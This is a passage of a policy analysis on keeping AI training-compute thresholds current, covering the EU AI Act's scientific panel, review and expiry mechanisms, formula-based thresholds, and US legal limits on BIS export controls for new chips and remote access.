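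The European Commission has filled all 60 places, mostly with academics. The rest come from bodies linked to the public sector, independent research organisations and civil society. The members' expertise includes "compute measurement", which is closer to the threshold's subject than anything in BIS's description of its committees. One member, Yoshua Bengio, had already called for the Commission to revise the threshold.

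The panel started late. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts to monitor models for a year, until the Commission's full powers began in August 2026. But the Commission did not appoint the panel's members until 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so there was nobody to send alerts for ten of those twelve months.

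The panel's strongest tool is the qualified alert. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains, the panel can issue one if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that the model meets the conditions for systemic risk in Article 51. The procedure has four steps:

- Any members can start preparing an alert on their own initiative.
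- A simple majority of the panel, 31 of the 60, votes to send it, with reasons and the relevant facts.
- The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide what to do. If it asks for more information, the alert doesn't count as complete until the information arrives.
- The AI Office either closes the alert or uses its powers to demand documents, evaluate the model or require changes. The alert can also lead the Commission to designate the model as posing systemic risk.

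The deadline gives the panel an advantage that no American committee has. The advantage is limited because the regulation lets the AI Office close an alert without giving reasons, although the Office must give them when it refuses the panel's request for information from a developer.

The panel would learn what hardware a developer had used by requesting information through the AI Office. If members suspect that a company trained a powerful model on analog chips and reported almost no floating-point operations, the member in charge of the task can, with the backing of a third of the panel, ask the Office to obtain the company's records. The Office has two weeks from a complete request to decide. If it agrees that the request is necessary and proportionate, only that member and two colleagues may read the documents. The other 57 members would then vote on the alert without having seen the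 main evidence. This rule protects trade secrets but makes it harder for the panel to use its many specialists on a question about unfamiliar hardware.

Even a successful alert would deal with only one model. The panel can also give an opinion on the threshold itself, because its tasks include advising on how to classify models. Its secretariat includes the Joint Research Centre, which had already released proposals for new thresholds. The Commission would normally have to publish the opinion, which would make its inaction more conspicuous. But it would face no deadline and could go on considering the question indefinitely.

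Hardware has not been among the panel's early priorities. At a special meeting on 9 October 2026, the members discussed models escaping human control. The panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The meeting on 23 November covered evaluations, cyberattacks, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. These priorities are sensible for a panel concerned with immediate danger, but they leave compute measurement to members who have time for it. Members may propose further topics.

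The AI Office has few people to handle the panel's alerts. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement was about to begin (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By October, the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). If several alerts arrived in the same fortnight, the unit would have to assess them alongside its other investigations, and closing an alert takes less work than following it up.

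### Whether chipmakers should advise on chip rules

Chipmakers know years in advance how fast their next products will be, how much memory they will have and which number formats they will use, but they also have the most to lose from controls. In the US, BIS invites them to advise it and tries to balance their interests, whereas the EU panel's rules exclude anyone with compromising ties to a provider of AI systems or models. The EU rules don't mention chipmakers, but they would cover ties to a company such as Nvidia, which also releases its own models.

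Outside members of the American committees represent their sector rather than serving as neutral experts. This makes clear whose interests they serve, but it also means that a member who argues for a higher limit is doing the job as intended, and BIS has to discount the advice accordingly. Including both large and small chipmakers helps less than it seems to, because even competing firms may all prefer a looser limit on exports to China.

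Competition between the companies is useful on narrower questions. If the maker of the analog chip told a committee that the chip should count as a 4-bit device, an engineer from a rival company would have both the knowledge and the motive to object. But companies are reluctant to describe unreleased products in front of rivals, so the committee may never hear the most valuable information. BIS could collect it from each company privately, though rivals would then have no chance to correct it.

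Advice from industry is most useful on what to measure and least useful on where to set the limit. Whether memory bandwidth will constrain the next generation of chips is a factual question, and BIS can check a forecast when the chips go on sale. Setting the limit is a choice between security and trade. If one committee member's best chip scores 4,700 and another's scores 6,000, a limit of 4,800 lets the first company export its chip and stops the second, even if the two agree completely about the engineering.

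By that reasoning, the EU has excluded more knowledge than it needed to. An academic can explain why a FLOP count fits analog hardware badly, but is unlikely to know how many analog chips a company will ship next year. The panel's rules partly remedy this. If at least three members ask, the chair can have the secretariat organise a hearing with outside parties, where chipmakers could describe upcoming hardware without voting on how to respond to it. The Commission must publish who took part and what the hearing concluded.

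## Scheduled reviews, sunset clauses and thresholds that adjust themselves

Neither the American advisory committees nor the EU's scientific panel has to examine a compute threshold by any particular date. Lawmakers can set a deadline by requiring regular reviews or by making a rule expire unless renewed. They can also write a formula that adjusts the threshold automatically as training runs grow. California requires a yearly review of its threshold, but the reviewers can only recommend a change, and the EU's review clause doesn't mention the compute threshold. Expiry has a poor record in American export law, where Congress let the main statute lapse for years and presidents kept the same controls in force. A formula would track the growth of training compute better than reviews or expiry dates, if regulators know how large the leading runs are and developers all count operations the same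 way.

### Reviews in the EU and California

The European Commission's *Article 112* page sets out the AI Act's review schedule. Each year, the Commission must assess whether to amend the lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses. It must report on transparency duties, supervision and the powers of the AI Office by 2 August 2028, and on the Act as a whole by 2 August 2029. None of these clauses mentions Article 51 or its 10^25 FLOP threshold. In 2026, the European Union amended the articles on either side of Article 112 but left the review schedule unchanged.

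The Commission could take up the threshold in its 2029 report, and Article 112 requires it to propose amendments if developments in technology make them necessary. But a proposal only starts the ordinary legislative process, and 2029 is late. If the compute used in the largest training run grew 4.5-fold a year from Grok-3's level in early 2025, it would reach about 4 × 10^29 FLOP by August 2029, 40,000 times the threshold.

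The Act lets the Commission amend the list of high-risk uses by delegated act and requires it to assess the list every year. The Commission can also amend the compute threshold by delegated act, but the Act does not require a yearly assessment of it. Parliament and the Council could have added that requirement in 2026 with a few words.

California's frontier-AI law, SB 53, requires the state's Department of Technology to review key definitions on a schedule but doesn't let it change them. According to the Department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, it must recommend to the Legislature by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether and how to update three definitions. The most important is "frontier model", currently defined as a model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. The other two determine which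 companies count as frontier developers and which of those are large, meaning that they have annual revenue above $500 million.

The Department may question any part of these definitions, including the unit, so it could recommend wording that covers analog chips, but it can't change the wording. It must also, by law, prefer definitions that a developer can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. A benchmark score is not available before training, so the Department will probably keep a count of operations and concentrate on the number used as the threshold.

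The timetable is slow even if everybody cooperates. The Department considers only comments that reached it before 1 June 2026, seven months before its deadline. In August 2026, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* entry, which tracks the yearly reports, listed none as filed. The governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (California Governor's Office, 2025), and it took effect the following January. If the Legislature passes a bill on the same schedule in 2027, a new threshold would apply from January 2028, 19 months after the comments closed. At a growth rate of 4.5-fold a year, the largest training run would grow about elevenfold in that time.

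The comment procedure is also no better than the federal advisory committees at getting information about unreleased chips, because the Department asks people to leave out confidential information and may publish every response with the sender's name.

The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* raises a different objection. It puts the usual doubling time of algorithmic efficiency at 16 months. At that rate, a developer could match a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today with 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP four years later, and the threshold would miss the new model while still covering the old one. The yearly review is not meant to solve this, because the Department's task is to keep the definition on models "at the frontier", which means following the largest runs upwards. The Legislature left smaller models for later. Its findings, reproduced in the Emerging Technology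 Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), acknowledge that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and may then require new legislation.

### Expiry and the Export Administration Act

The United States has long used expiry dates in export control. The Export Administration Act of 1979 was the legal basis for controls on dual-use goods, including computers. Its original term ended in 1989, and Congress then extended it for short periods, according to the Congressional Research Service report *The Export Administration Act*.

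The Act ran out in 1994. President Clinton used emergency powers to continue the existing regulations, telling Congress that without controls foreign buyers would have "unrestricted access" to American products and technology (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 1994). Congress revived the Act in 2000, but only until 20 August 2001 (Congressional Research Service, *Export Administration Act of 1979 Reauthorization*, 2002). Three days before that date, President Bush declared another emergency, and he later described the threat behind it as the one "caused by the lapse" of the Act (*House Document 107-235*, 2002). The controls then ran on emergency powers until Congress passed ECRA in the summer of 2018. The Act had been in force for less than a year since the summer of 1994.

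Congress did try to replace the law. Senator Mike Enzi, who had sponsored a new bill, counted 12 attempts to change it since 1994 (*Export Administration Act of 2001*, Congressional Record). A House committee attached 35 amendments to the companion bill, according to Fergusson, Shuey and Elwell's *Export Administration Act of 1979 Reauthorization* (2003). The options they gave Congress still included leaving the President to continue the controls under emergency authority.

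An expiry date puts pressure on lawmakers only if something they value stops on that date, and here nothing did. Exporters still needed licences, officials still issued them, and a member of Congress who disliked the latest bill could vote against it without putting the controls at risk. The technical limits also stayed the same, because the emergency orders that replaced the lapsed law as their legal authority carried over the regulations as a whole.

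Expiry ended some of the temporary 0Y521 entries, but it didn't make BIS update the geospatial-imagery entry before renewing it. If Congress made the TPP limit of 4,800 expire after two years, BIS could likewise reissue the same figure on the last day. The deadline would be more useful if BIS had to show, before renewing the limit, how many products it now covered and which of them BIS had meant to control.

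If the limit disappeared when BIS missed its review deadline, chipmakers would gain from delay. If a much lower limit replaced it, they would press BIS to finish on time, but an ordinary delay inside the agency could then stop sales of harmless chips.

The EU AI Act gives the Commission a five-year power to change its compute threshold, but the threshold itself has no end date. If Parliament or the Council opposed renewing that power, the threshold would stay at 10^25 FLOP unless new legislation changed it. The yearly assessment of prohibited practices and high-risk uses would also end, because Article 112 ties it to the same term.

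### The proposal for 10^26 FLOP and two reviews a year

The most detailed plan for keeping the EU threshold current comes from *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), one of the outside studies that the Joint Research Centre released in October 2025. The study recommends using the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a fixed level of capability, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given capability needs.

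Better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold. Society's growing defences, some of them built with other AI models, are a reason to raise it, and so is the regulator's limited capacity to assess models.

The size of the capacity problem is hard to estimate. Erben and colleagues projected how many models would have passed 10^25 FLOP by August 2025, January 2026 and August 2026. Across those dates, their uncertainty range runs from 25 to 2,007 models. The AI Office's 36 evaluation staff would have more than one person per model at the low end and about 56 models each at the high end.

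They therefore recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, arguing that the present one covers too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They see lowering it again as a last resort, because that would bring those models back in. If a small model turned out to be dangerous, the Commission could designate it individually.

The recommended threshold of 10^26 is already becoming outdated. At 4.5-fold a year, the largest training run grows nearly sixfold in the 14 months from October 2025 to December 2026, so an equivalent threshold would now be close to 6 × 10^26. Epoch AI's central projection is that about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 by the start of 2027, more than the 10 to 20 that the proposal aims for.

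The study compares three ways of updating the threshold:

| Approach | How the threshold changes | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic threshold | It follows the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of its size | Developers find it hard to plan; the number ignores gains in algorithmic efficiency |
| Regular review | The regulator resets it once or twice a year after consulting industry and experts | Developers can time their projects around the reviews; a breakthrough may come between them |
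| Ongoing assessment | A standing expert body changes it when the evidence calls for it | The body needs staff and expertise; developers may face new duties unexpectedly |

Developers could try to influence any of these by choosing what to disclose and when. The study's summary recommends reviews twice a year, covering the number of models above the threshold, recent gains in capability and evidence on algorithmic efficiency. Its detailed chapter leans towards ongoing assessment, because permanent staff would build up expertise that an occasional committee lacks. The two approaches are compatible, since permanent staff could also carry out scheduled reviews. The regulator would also publish non-binding forecasts of how the threshold was likely to change, to help developers plan training runs of two to six months.

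Erben and colleagues name two developments that would defeat the plan. Developers might keep reusing old base models and improve them after the main training run, raising capability with little extra compute. They saw no sign of this in 2025. They worried more that efficiency might improve faster than compute grows, in which case the regulator would have to lower the threshold and perhaps exempt models built before a certain date.

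### The arithmetic of a threshold tied to the largest run

Suppose a regulator sets a fixed threshold at a tenth of the largest training run. If the largest run then grows 4.5-fold a year, it will be 10 × 4.5^t times the threshold after t years.

| Time since the regulator set the threshold | Growth of the largest run | Largest run ÷ threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 6 months | 2.1 | 21 |
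| 1 year | 4.5 | 45 |
| 18 months | 9.5 | 95 |
| 2 years | 20 | 203 |
| 3 years | 91 | 911 |

The gap grows by a factor of 4.5 each year, so it widens from one order of magnitude to two after 1.53 years and to three after another 1.53 years.

A regulator who reviews the threshold every six months has to allow for the largest training run to slightly more than double between reviews. If the largest run is now 10^27 FLOP and the regulator wants the threshold to stay at or above a tenth of the largest run, the threshold has to start at 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about a fifth of the largest run at the start and a tenth by the next review.

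This works only if the regulator can change the number on the day of the review. The delegated-act procedure would take the Commission six to 15 months. At 15 months, a threshold meant to last six months has to allow for 21 months of growth, or almost 14-fold. The Commission would have to propose a number 1.4 times as large as the biggest training run in existence, and two more reviews would fall due before it took effect. Even with the six-month procedure, the proposed number would have to be 45 percent of the biggest run. Twice-yearly reviews therefore fit the EU's procedure only if the Commission adopts a formula once and uses it to calculate the later numbers. No one has tested whether Article 51(3) permits that. Parliament and the Council could veto the formula but not the individual numbers, and either might object to that.

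The simplest formula is a timetable that raises the threshold 4.5-fold every January. Developers could know their duties years ahead, and nobody would need to know the size of anyone's training run to set the threshold. But the threshold would keep rising at the same rate even if growth in training runs slowed. If the largest run only doubled each year, it would grow 8-fold in three years while the threshold rose 91-fold. A threshold that began at a tenth of the largest run would then be above it, and the rule would cover no models.

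A threshold set in dollars also allows more compute as prices fall, without anyone changing it. Erben and colleagues put the cost of 10^25 FLOP at roughly $7 million and estimate that a dollar buys about 35% more compute each year. At that price, the $100 million in New York's law buys about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, an amount that grows much more slowly than the largest runs do. Erben and colleagues consider a cost threshold workable but harder to administer, since nobody has settled whether to include salaries or failed experiments.

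Some researchers want the threshold to fall over time instead. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide ceiling on the compute used in training runs. An expert panel would lower the ceiling whenever a model reached a given score on a broad set of capability tests with less compute than the previous best. With efficiency doubling every 16 months, a limit of 10^26 would fall to 5 × 10^25 in that time. A threshold that followed the largest runs would rise to 7.4 × 10^26 over the same period, about 15 times as high. The choice of formula therefore depends on whether lawmakers want to track the leading developers or a given level of danger.

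### When developers count different operations

A formula that follows the largest run relies on one developer's operations being comparable with another's. The operations may not be comparable if one developer uses BitNet, a type of language model whose weights take only one bit each and which replaces most multiplications with much simpler steps. Erben and colleagues note that a conventional 16-bit multiplication and addition together use 7.66 picojoules, against 0.20 for the BitNet equivalent, a ratio of about 38. Training compute is usually estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, and they suggest that the six could fall to as little as 0.16 for such models.

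That conversion is questionable. They recommend counting the operations a computer actually performs, but the factor of 38 comes from energy use, not from the number of operations. Under the Commission's guidelines, which ignore precision, the total would not shrink in this way. On a literal reading of the Act, one-bit arithmetic might not count at all.

Either method can distort the formula's result. Suppose the largest run is 10^27 FLOP, the runner-up's is 5 × 10^26, and the threshold is a tenth of the largest, or 10^26. If the leader had instead trained an equally large model with one-bit weights, its run would count as 2.6 × 10^25 under the energy conversion. The runner-up's run would then be the largest, the threshold would drop to 5 × 10^25, and what may be the most capable model in the world would fall below it.

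Counting every step equally causes the reverse problem. If the leader spends the energy it saves on 38 times as many steps, its run counts as 3.8 × 10^28 and the threshold rises to 3.8 × 10^27. The runner-up, still using conventional arithmetic, no longer has any extra duties, although its model is as capable as before.

The formula, unlike a fixed threshold, would work much better if every developer switched hardware at once, because the compute counts for the largest run and all the others would change by the same factor. The difficulty comes during the transition, which may last for years, when old and new hardware are both in use. A regulator could keep a separate count for each kind of hardware, but would then need another measure, such as performance on common tests, to relate the counts.

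### When developers stop publishing their compute

The largest known run may be much smaller than the actual largest run. Erben and colleagues write that developers rarely report training compute. They found that, among companies that had recently released reasoning models, only China's DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training. If the leading developers published nothing for two years while their runs kept growing 4.5-fold a year, a threshold meant to be a tenth of the largest run would be about a two-hundredth of it.

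The leading developer has little reason to disclose the size of its training run. The threshold is always a tenth of that run, so its own model is above the threshold whatever it reports. Staying silent would keep smaller rivals covered, because a larger published figure would raise the threshold and release them from their duties. A company that wanted to help its smaller partners could overstate its run, so the regulator would have to check the figure before letting it move the threshold.

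Outside estimates are a weak substitute. If a regulator had applied the formula to Grok-3's estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in early 2025 would have been 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's method of estimating compute from benchmark scores is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and an error of up to that size could have put the threshold anywhere between 2.1 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. A developer with a model at 5 × 10^25 FLOP could not have known whether the rules applied.

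The Commission can get better figures because developers above the threshold have to notify it and show how much compute they used. But if the Commission published a threshold of a tenth of the largest run, anyone could multiply by ten and learn a number the leading developer had kept secret. Erben and colleagues suggest basing the threshold on the overall trend among leading models, which would hide any one company's figure better and make the threshold less sensitive to a single announcement.

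Regulators could also estimate the largest training run from the hardware. Erben and colleagues note that the 2023 US executive order on AI required companies to report computing clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 FLOP per second. A cluster that size, working at half its peak for 90 days, performs 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP. This is only an upper limit on the compute its owner used for training, since the chips may have spent much of the time answering users' questions.

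## How far US courts let agencies stretch old statutes to new hardware

BIS can rewrite a chip limit in a day, but only within the authority Congress has given it. Congress wrote ECRA in 2018 around items that cross a border or change hands, but a Chinese company can now train a model on American chips that stay outside China. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. This weakened federal regulators generally but affected export controls much less, because Congress has kept most lawsuits against BIS out of ordinary court review. BIS therefore runs little legal risk when it restricts a new kind of chip. Part of its November 2026 rule on rented computing power is more vulnerable to legal challenge, and a domestic compute rule would be more vulnerable still.

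### From Chevron to Loper Bright

For forty years, judges settled many disputes over agencies' powers with a test from Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council (1984). According to Kelley Drye's *Supreme Court Overrules Chevron*, a court first asked whether Congress had "directly spoken to the precise question at issue". If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency, even if the judges preferred a different one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations*, the test rested on the assumptions that ambiguity meant Congress wanted the agency to fill the gap, and that agencies had more expertise and political accountability than courts.

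Chevron suited regulators of fast-changing hardware. If a statute from the 1980s covered "computers" and an agency decided that the word included a photonic accelerator, Chevron required only a reasonable argument for that reading.

On 28 June 2024, in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo, the Supreme Court overruled Chevron by six votes to two and held that courts "must exercise their independent judgment" on whether an agency has stayed within its authority. According to *Supreme Court Overturns Chevron Deference in Loper Bright Decision*, the federal fisheries service had paid for observers on New England boats until 2020. It then approved a rule that made fishermen pay if federal money ran out, which could cost them up to 20 percent of their annual returns. The fisheries statute didn't provide for this, but the lower courts had deferred to the Commerce Department, which includes both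 the fisheries service and BIS.

Agencies keep the discretion that Congress expressly gives them. *After Chevron*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, points out that Chevron was never the source of an agency's power to set standards under an express delegation, and that Congress may delegate this way as long as it supplies an "intelligible principle". If a statute required reports on any computing cluster "above a capacity that the Secretary sets", the Secretary could choose 10^20 operations per second one year and 10^21 a few years later, and a court would respect both choices. If the statute said only "large computers", the court would decide for itself whether that included a rack of analog chips.

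Many statutes fall between those two. After the Supreme Court's decision, a district court upheld the fishing rule again, and the challengers appealed to the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which filed one of seven outside briefs, says the briefs argue, among other things, that "necessary and appropriate" authority was misused. The outcome matters for hardware because ECRA contains a similar catch-all power.

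### Why chip controls escape most of this

The Supreme Court based Loper Bright largely on section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how courts review agency actions. ECRA exempts BIS from the Act's provisions on judicial review, so section 706 does not apply in a case about a chip control.

Lawyers disagree about how much of the ruling still applies despite that exemption. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* notes that the justices made no explicit exception for national security or foreign affairs, so the ruling may apply to Commerce Department rules until someone tests the question in court. Venable's *Impact of Loper Bright on International Trade Issues* predicts that the executive will keep control of foreign-policy decisions. Challengers could build a better argument on *Is Trade Special*, a paper on judicial deference in trade cases, which reads Loper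 Bright as rejecting Chevron on constitutional grounds as well as under the Administrative Procedure Act. If the Constitution makes judges responsible for interpreting statutes, Congress can't have given BIS that responsibility merely by exempting it from section 706.

Even if a court accepted this, it would still need a reason to hear the case. The leading decision is *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), from the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In 2020 the Commerce Department concluded that a spinning mill in Xinjiang used forced labour and put it on the Entity List, which generally cuts listed foreign organisations off from American exports. The mill argued that ECRA ties the list to a subsection about weapons, terrorism, threatening military programmes and critical infrastructure. Human rights protection appears only in a different subsection.

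Because ECRA blocks ordinary review, the mill had to argue that the Department had acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its powers. A plaintiff who makes this claim has to show three things:

- The statute rules out review by implication rather than expressly.
- No other procedure exists for bringing the claim.
- The agency plainly exceeded its powers and broke a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory".

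The judges repeated an earlier description of such a claim as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a long throw in American football that rarely succeeds. The mill lost on the last condition because ECRA lets the Secretary of Commerce take "any other action as is necessary" to carry out the law unless something else prohibits it. Protecting human rights is one of the law's stated purposes, and nothing in it forbade listing companies for that reason. The court also gave the Department extra deference because the case concerned foreign policy.

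That decision predates Loper Bright, but most of its reasoning doesn't depend on Chevron. The D.C. Circuit had already held, in a case brought by FedEx, that *ultra vires* review is harder on challengers than Chevron was. Export plaintiffs therefore gained little when Loper Bright overruled Chevron. A judge could now read ECRA independently, conclude that BIS had misread it, and still dismiss the case because *ultra vires* review doesn't correct ordinary mistakes.

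Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, also expects courts to uphold BIS's broad judgements about national security. Moloney advises the officials who run the Entity List to give companies factual reasons and cite the ECRA provision each listing relies on. BIS could do the same for chips with little effort.

Ordinary judicial review let the drone maker DJI challenge the Defense Department in ways that aren't open to a company BIS restricts under ECRA. The Department had repeatedly put DJI on a separate list of Chinese military companies, under a different statute. DJI argued that the Department lacked evidence, had explained itself badly and had violated DJI's right to due process. In August 2026, the D.C. Circuit affirmed in part, reversed in part and sent the case back to the lower court (*SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*).

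### What the shield leaves open

The Changji decision gives BIS even more room with its own regulations than with the statute. The mill also complained that the Department had ignored its own requirement of "specific and articulable facts", but the judges doubted that breaking a regulation could ever support an *ultra vires* claim. The 2023 entry covers circuits with "digital processing units", while the imaginary analog chip multiplies with voltages and currents. If BIS announced that the entry already covered the chip, its maker would complain that BIS had misread its own regulation, and the court might refuse to consider that complaint.

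A company that broke the rule and contested the penalty would probably do better, because ECRA preserves its right to a hearing. Miller & Chevalier add that export control enforcement may also be limited by another 2024 ruling, SEC v. Jarkesy, in which the Supreme Court held that people accused of securities fraud are entitled to a jury when the government seeks civil fines. But few chipmakers would risk a penalty and the loss of future licences to find out whether an analog chip legally counts as digital.

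ECRA contains some specific prohibitions, including one that bears on the H200: "no fee may be charged in connection with" a licence application. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) examines the arrangement under which Nvidia may sell that chip to China while the government collects 25 percent. In January 2026, BIS agreed to consider licences on condition that the chips pass a test in the United States. Chips made in Taiwan therefore enter the country first and incur a 25 percent import tariff, which President Trump imposed the day before BIS issued its rule.

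Opponents can argue that the tariff is in effect a licence fee. Supporters can reply that it might apply to some chips imported for use in America and wouldn't apply to chips made in America and exported. The Congressional Research Service found no court decision on the ban on licence fees. Unlike the mill in Xinjiang, a challenger could point to a clear prohibition, but would still have to persuade the court that the tariff is a fee. The obvious plaintiff, a chipmaker, would also rather pay 25 percent than lose its licence.

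Section 1758 requires BIS to hold a comment period and weigh a list of effects, so it imposes more requirements than BIS's general powers do. A BIS lawyer who wanted to give challengers the fewest legal grounds would therefore use the general powers for a new chip, as BIS did in 2022.

### The tariff ruling and major questions

Under the major-questions doctrine, an agency needs "clear congressional authorization" for action of extraordinary economic and political significance, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains. Courts are even more suspicious when the agency bases its claim to such a power on an old statute that nobody had used that way. The Supreme Court has relied on this reasoning to block the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt and a vaccine mandate covering 84 million people.

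In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (February 2026), the Supreme Court considered tariffs that President Trump had imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the emergency law that kept export controls in force for most of the years between 1994 and 2018. The government relied on the President's power to "regulate" importation. Six justices held that this power doesn't include taxing imports.

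Only three of the six, Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, relied on the major-questions doctrine. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought the ordinary meaning of the words was enough. The three dissenters, led by Justice Kavanaugh, proposed an exception to the doctrine for foreign affairs. Roberts rejected that exception for tariffs because the Constitution gives the tariff power to Congress alone. He left open whether it might apply to "other powers that implicate foreign affairs".

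A chipmaker that invoked the doctrine against BIS would need five votes. Even if it kept all three justices who applied the doctrine to tariffs, it would need two of the other six. Three of those had found the doctrine unnecessary, and three wanted an exception for foreign affairs. The facts would also favour the chipmaker less than they favoured the tariff challengers. No President had used the emergency law for tariffs in almost fifty years, whereas Congress wrote ECRA to control exports and BIS uses it for that every day.

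A statute's silence counts against the agency under the major-questions doctrine but in its favour under *ultra vires* review, because there the plaintiff must point to a clear prohibition. A court reviewing a chip control would have to decide which approach governs, and the D.C. Circuit's precedents favour *ultra vires* review. The tariff case didn't raise this problem because its plaintiffs could get ordinary judicial review.

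### From new chips to rented chips

ECRA covers "the export, reexport, and in-country transfer of items" under US jurisdiction. The table orders some new situations by how far BIS would have to stretch those words.

| Situation | What BIS would do | What a court would have to accept |
|---|---|---|
| A photonic or analog chip goes on sale | Add a control-list entry | A chip is an item, whatever physics it uses |
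| A foreign company makes a chip with American parts | Apply the entry to that chip | The American content brings the chip under US jurisdiction |
| An American company ships chips to a foreign data centre that will rent them to a Chinese company | Require a licence for the shipment | Renting out computing power is an end use that BIS may restrict |
| A foreign data centre that already owns the chips takes on a Chinese customer | Require a licence for the new use | The new use is an in-country transfer |
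| A data centre in Virginia rents chips to a company in Shanghai | License the remote access itself | Using a chip from a distance is an export |

Applying the statute to the photonic chip takes almost no interpretation, because the statute doesn't depend on how a chip calculates. BIS might choose a bad measure for the chip, but a court couldn't review that choice. In the EU, by contrast, the Commission can change the compute threshold by delegated act but can't change the AI Act's definition of a floating-point operation.

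Existing American export controls cover a foreign-made item if it contains more than a minimal share of American content. A chip with no American content, made without American technology, would not be covered, however BIS classified it.

Remote access is difficult because the user receives only results. Suppose a data centre in Spain installs 5,000 American chips and rents them to a developer headquartered in Shanghai. The developer sends its data and code there and gets back a trained model, but the chips stay in Spain.

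In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote access under ECRA. In November, BIS instead restricted the export of chips to data centres that will supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

### The argument over the November rule

BIS can begin with the text of ECRA, which requires the Secretary to keep a list of "foreign persons and end-uses" that threaten national security. Congress therefore expected BIS to ask what a buyer would do with an item as well as who the buyer was. The related policy provision, which Moloney quotes, covers items for use in "military programs that could pose a threat" to the United States or its allies. BIS justifies the rule in similar terms, citing AI models that could help develop weapons or support cyber-espionage.

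The agency also calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls". An exporter already needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company in Spain, and it would be odd if that company could avoid the requirement by renting the same chips from a Spanish neighbour. BIS says in a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the control is meant to stop this kind of circumvention. If the wording about end uses were not enough, BIS would still have the catch-all power it used to win the Changji case.

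A challenger would answer that Congress named three activities and remote access isn't one of them. On this view, when BIS regulates a data centre's customers, it is controlling a service and using the chip as an excuse. The House vote seems to support this, since 369 members probably wouldn't have voted to add a power that BIS already had.

The D.C. Circuit rejected nearly the same argument in 2022. The Xinjiang mill cited a bill that would have added serious human-rights abuses to the purposes tied to the Entity List. Both chambers had passed versions of that bill, whereas the Remote Access Security Act has passed only the House. The court replied that the amendment would still have been useful because it would have settled the dispute, and that an unenacted bill can't create a clear and mandatory limit. House members may similarly have voted for the Remote Access Security Act to remove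 doubt, or to cover cases such as the data centre in Virginia, where there is no export through which BIS could regulate the chip.

A better objection is that the rule reaches well beyond the military purposes BIS cites. The exporter would need a licence even if the Shanghai developer were training a customer-service chatbot. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use, because it saw less danger in them. BIS can cite that exemption to show that it considered the risk, but the chatbot developer can also cite it to ask for the same treatment. BIS will decide licence applications case by case, so a court could leave the chatbot to that process.

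A challenger might also object to who wrote the rule. According to the press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it and directed its issuance. ECRA gives the relevant powers to the Secretary of Commerce, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy. The objection probably wouldn't succeed, because the Secretary acts for the President under ECRA, and showing that someone else drafted the rule falls far short of showing that a prohibition was violated.

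BIS's position is weaker when the chips are already abroad. Suppose the Spanish data centre bought its chips in 2025 for European customers and signs the Shanghai developer in 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the control applies to such a change of use even if the current owner took no part in the original export. BIS treats the change as an in-country transfer. That category fits a civilian laboratory that starts using a machine for missile research, but it is more of a stretch when the owner keeps renting out the same chips in the same building and only the customer is new.

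BIS was cautious about data centres that already served such customers when it published the rule, giving them 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Nobody disputes that BIS can refuse new chips to a data centre, so this threat is easier to defend than a fine for past rentals. Morrison Foerster still calls some of BIS's assertions about the legal status of past rentals "contestable". An operator that BIS penalised for rentals before November 2026 would have a much stronger case than an exporter that objected to the whole rule.

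BIS would probably win a challenge to the licence requirement for new shipments, but the change-of-use requirement is the part most likely to fail. A lawsuit may not come soon, because chipmakers and data centres depend on BIS for licences. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider raising their concerns with the agency or in public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

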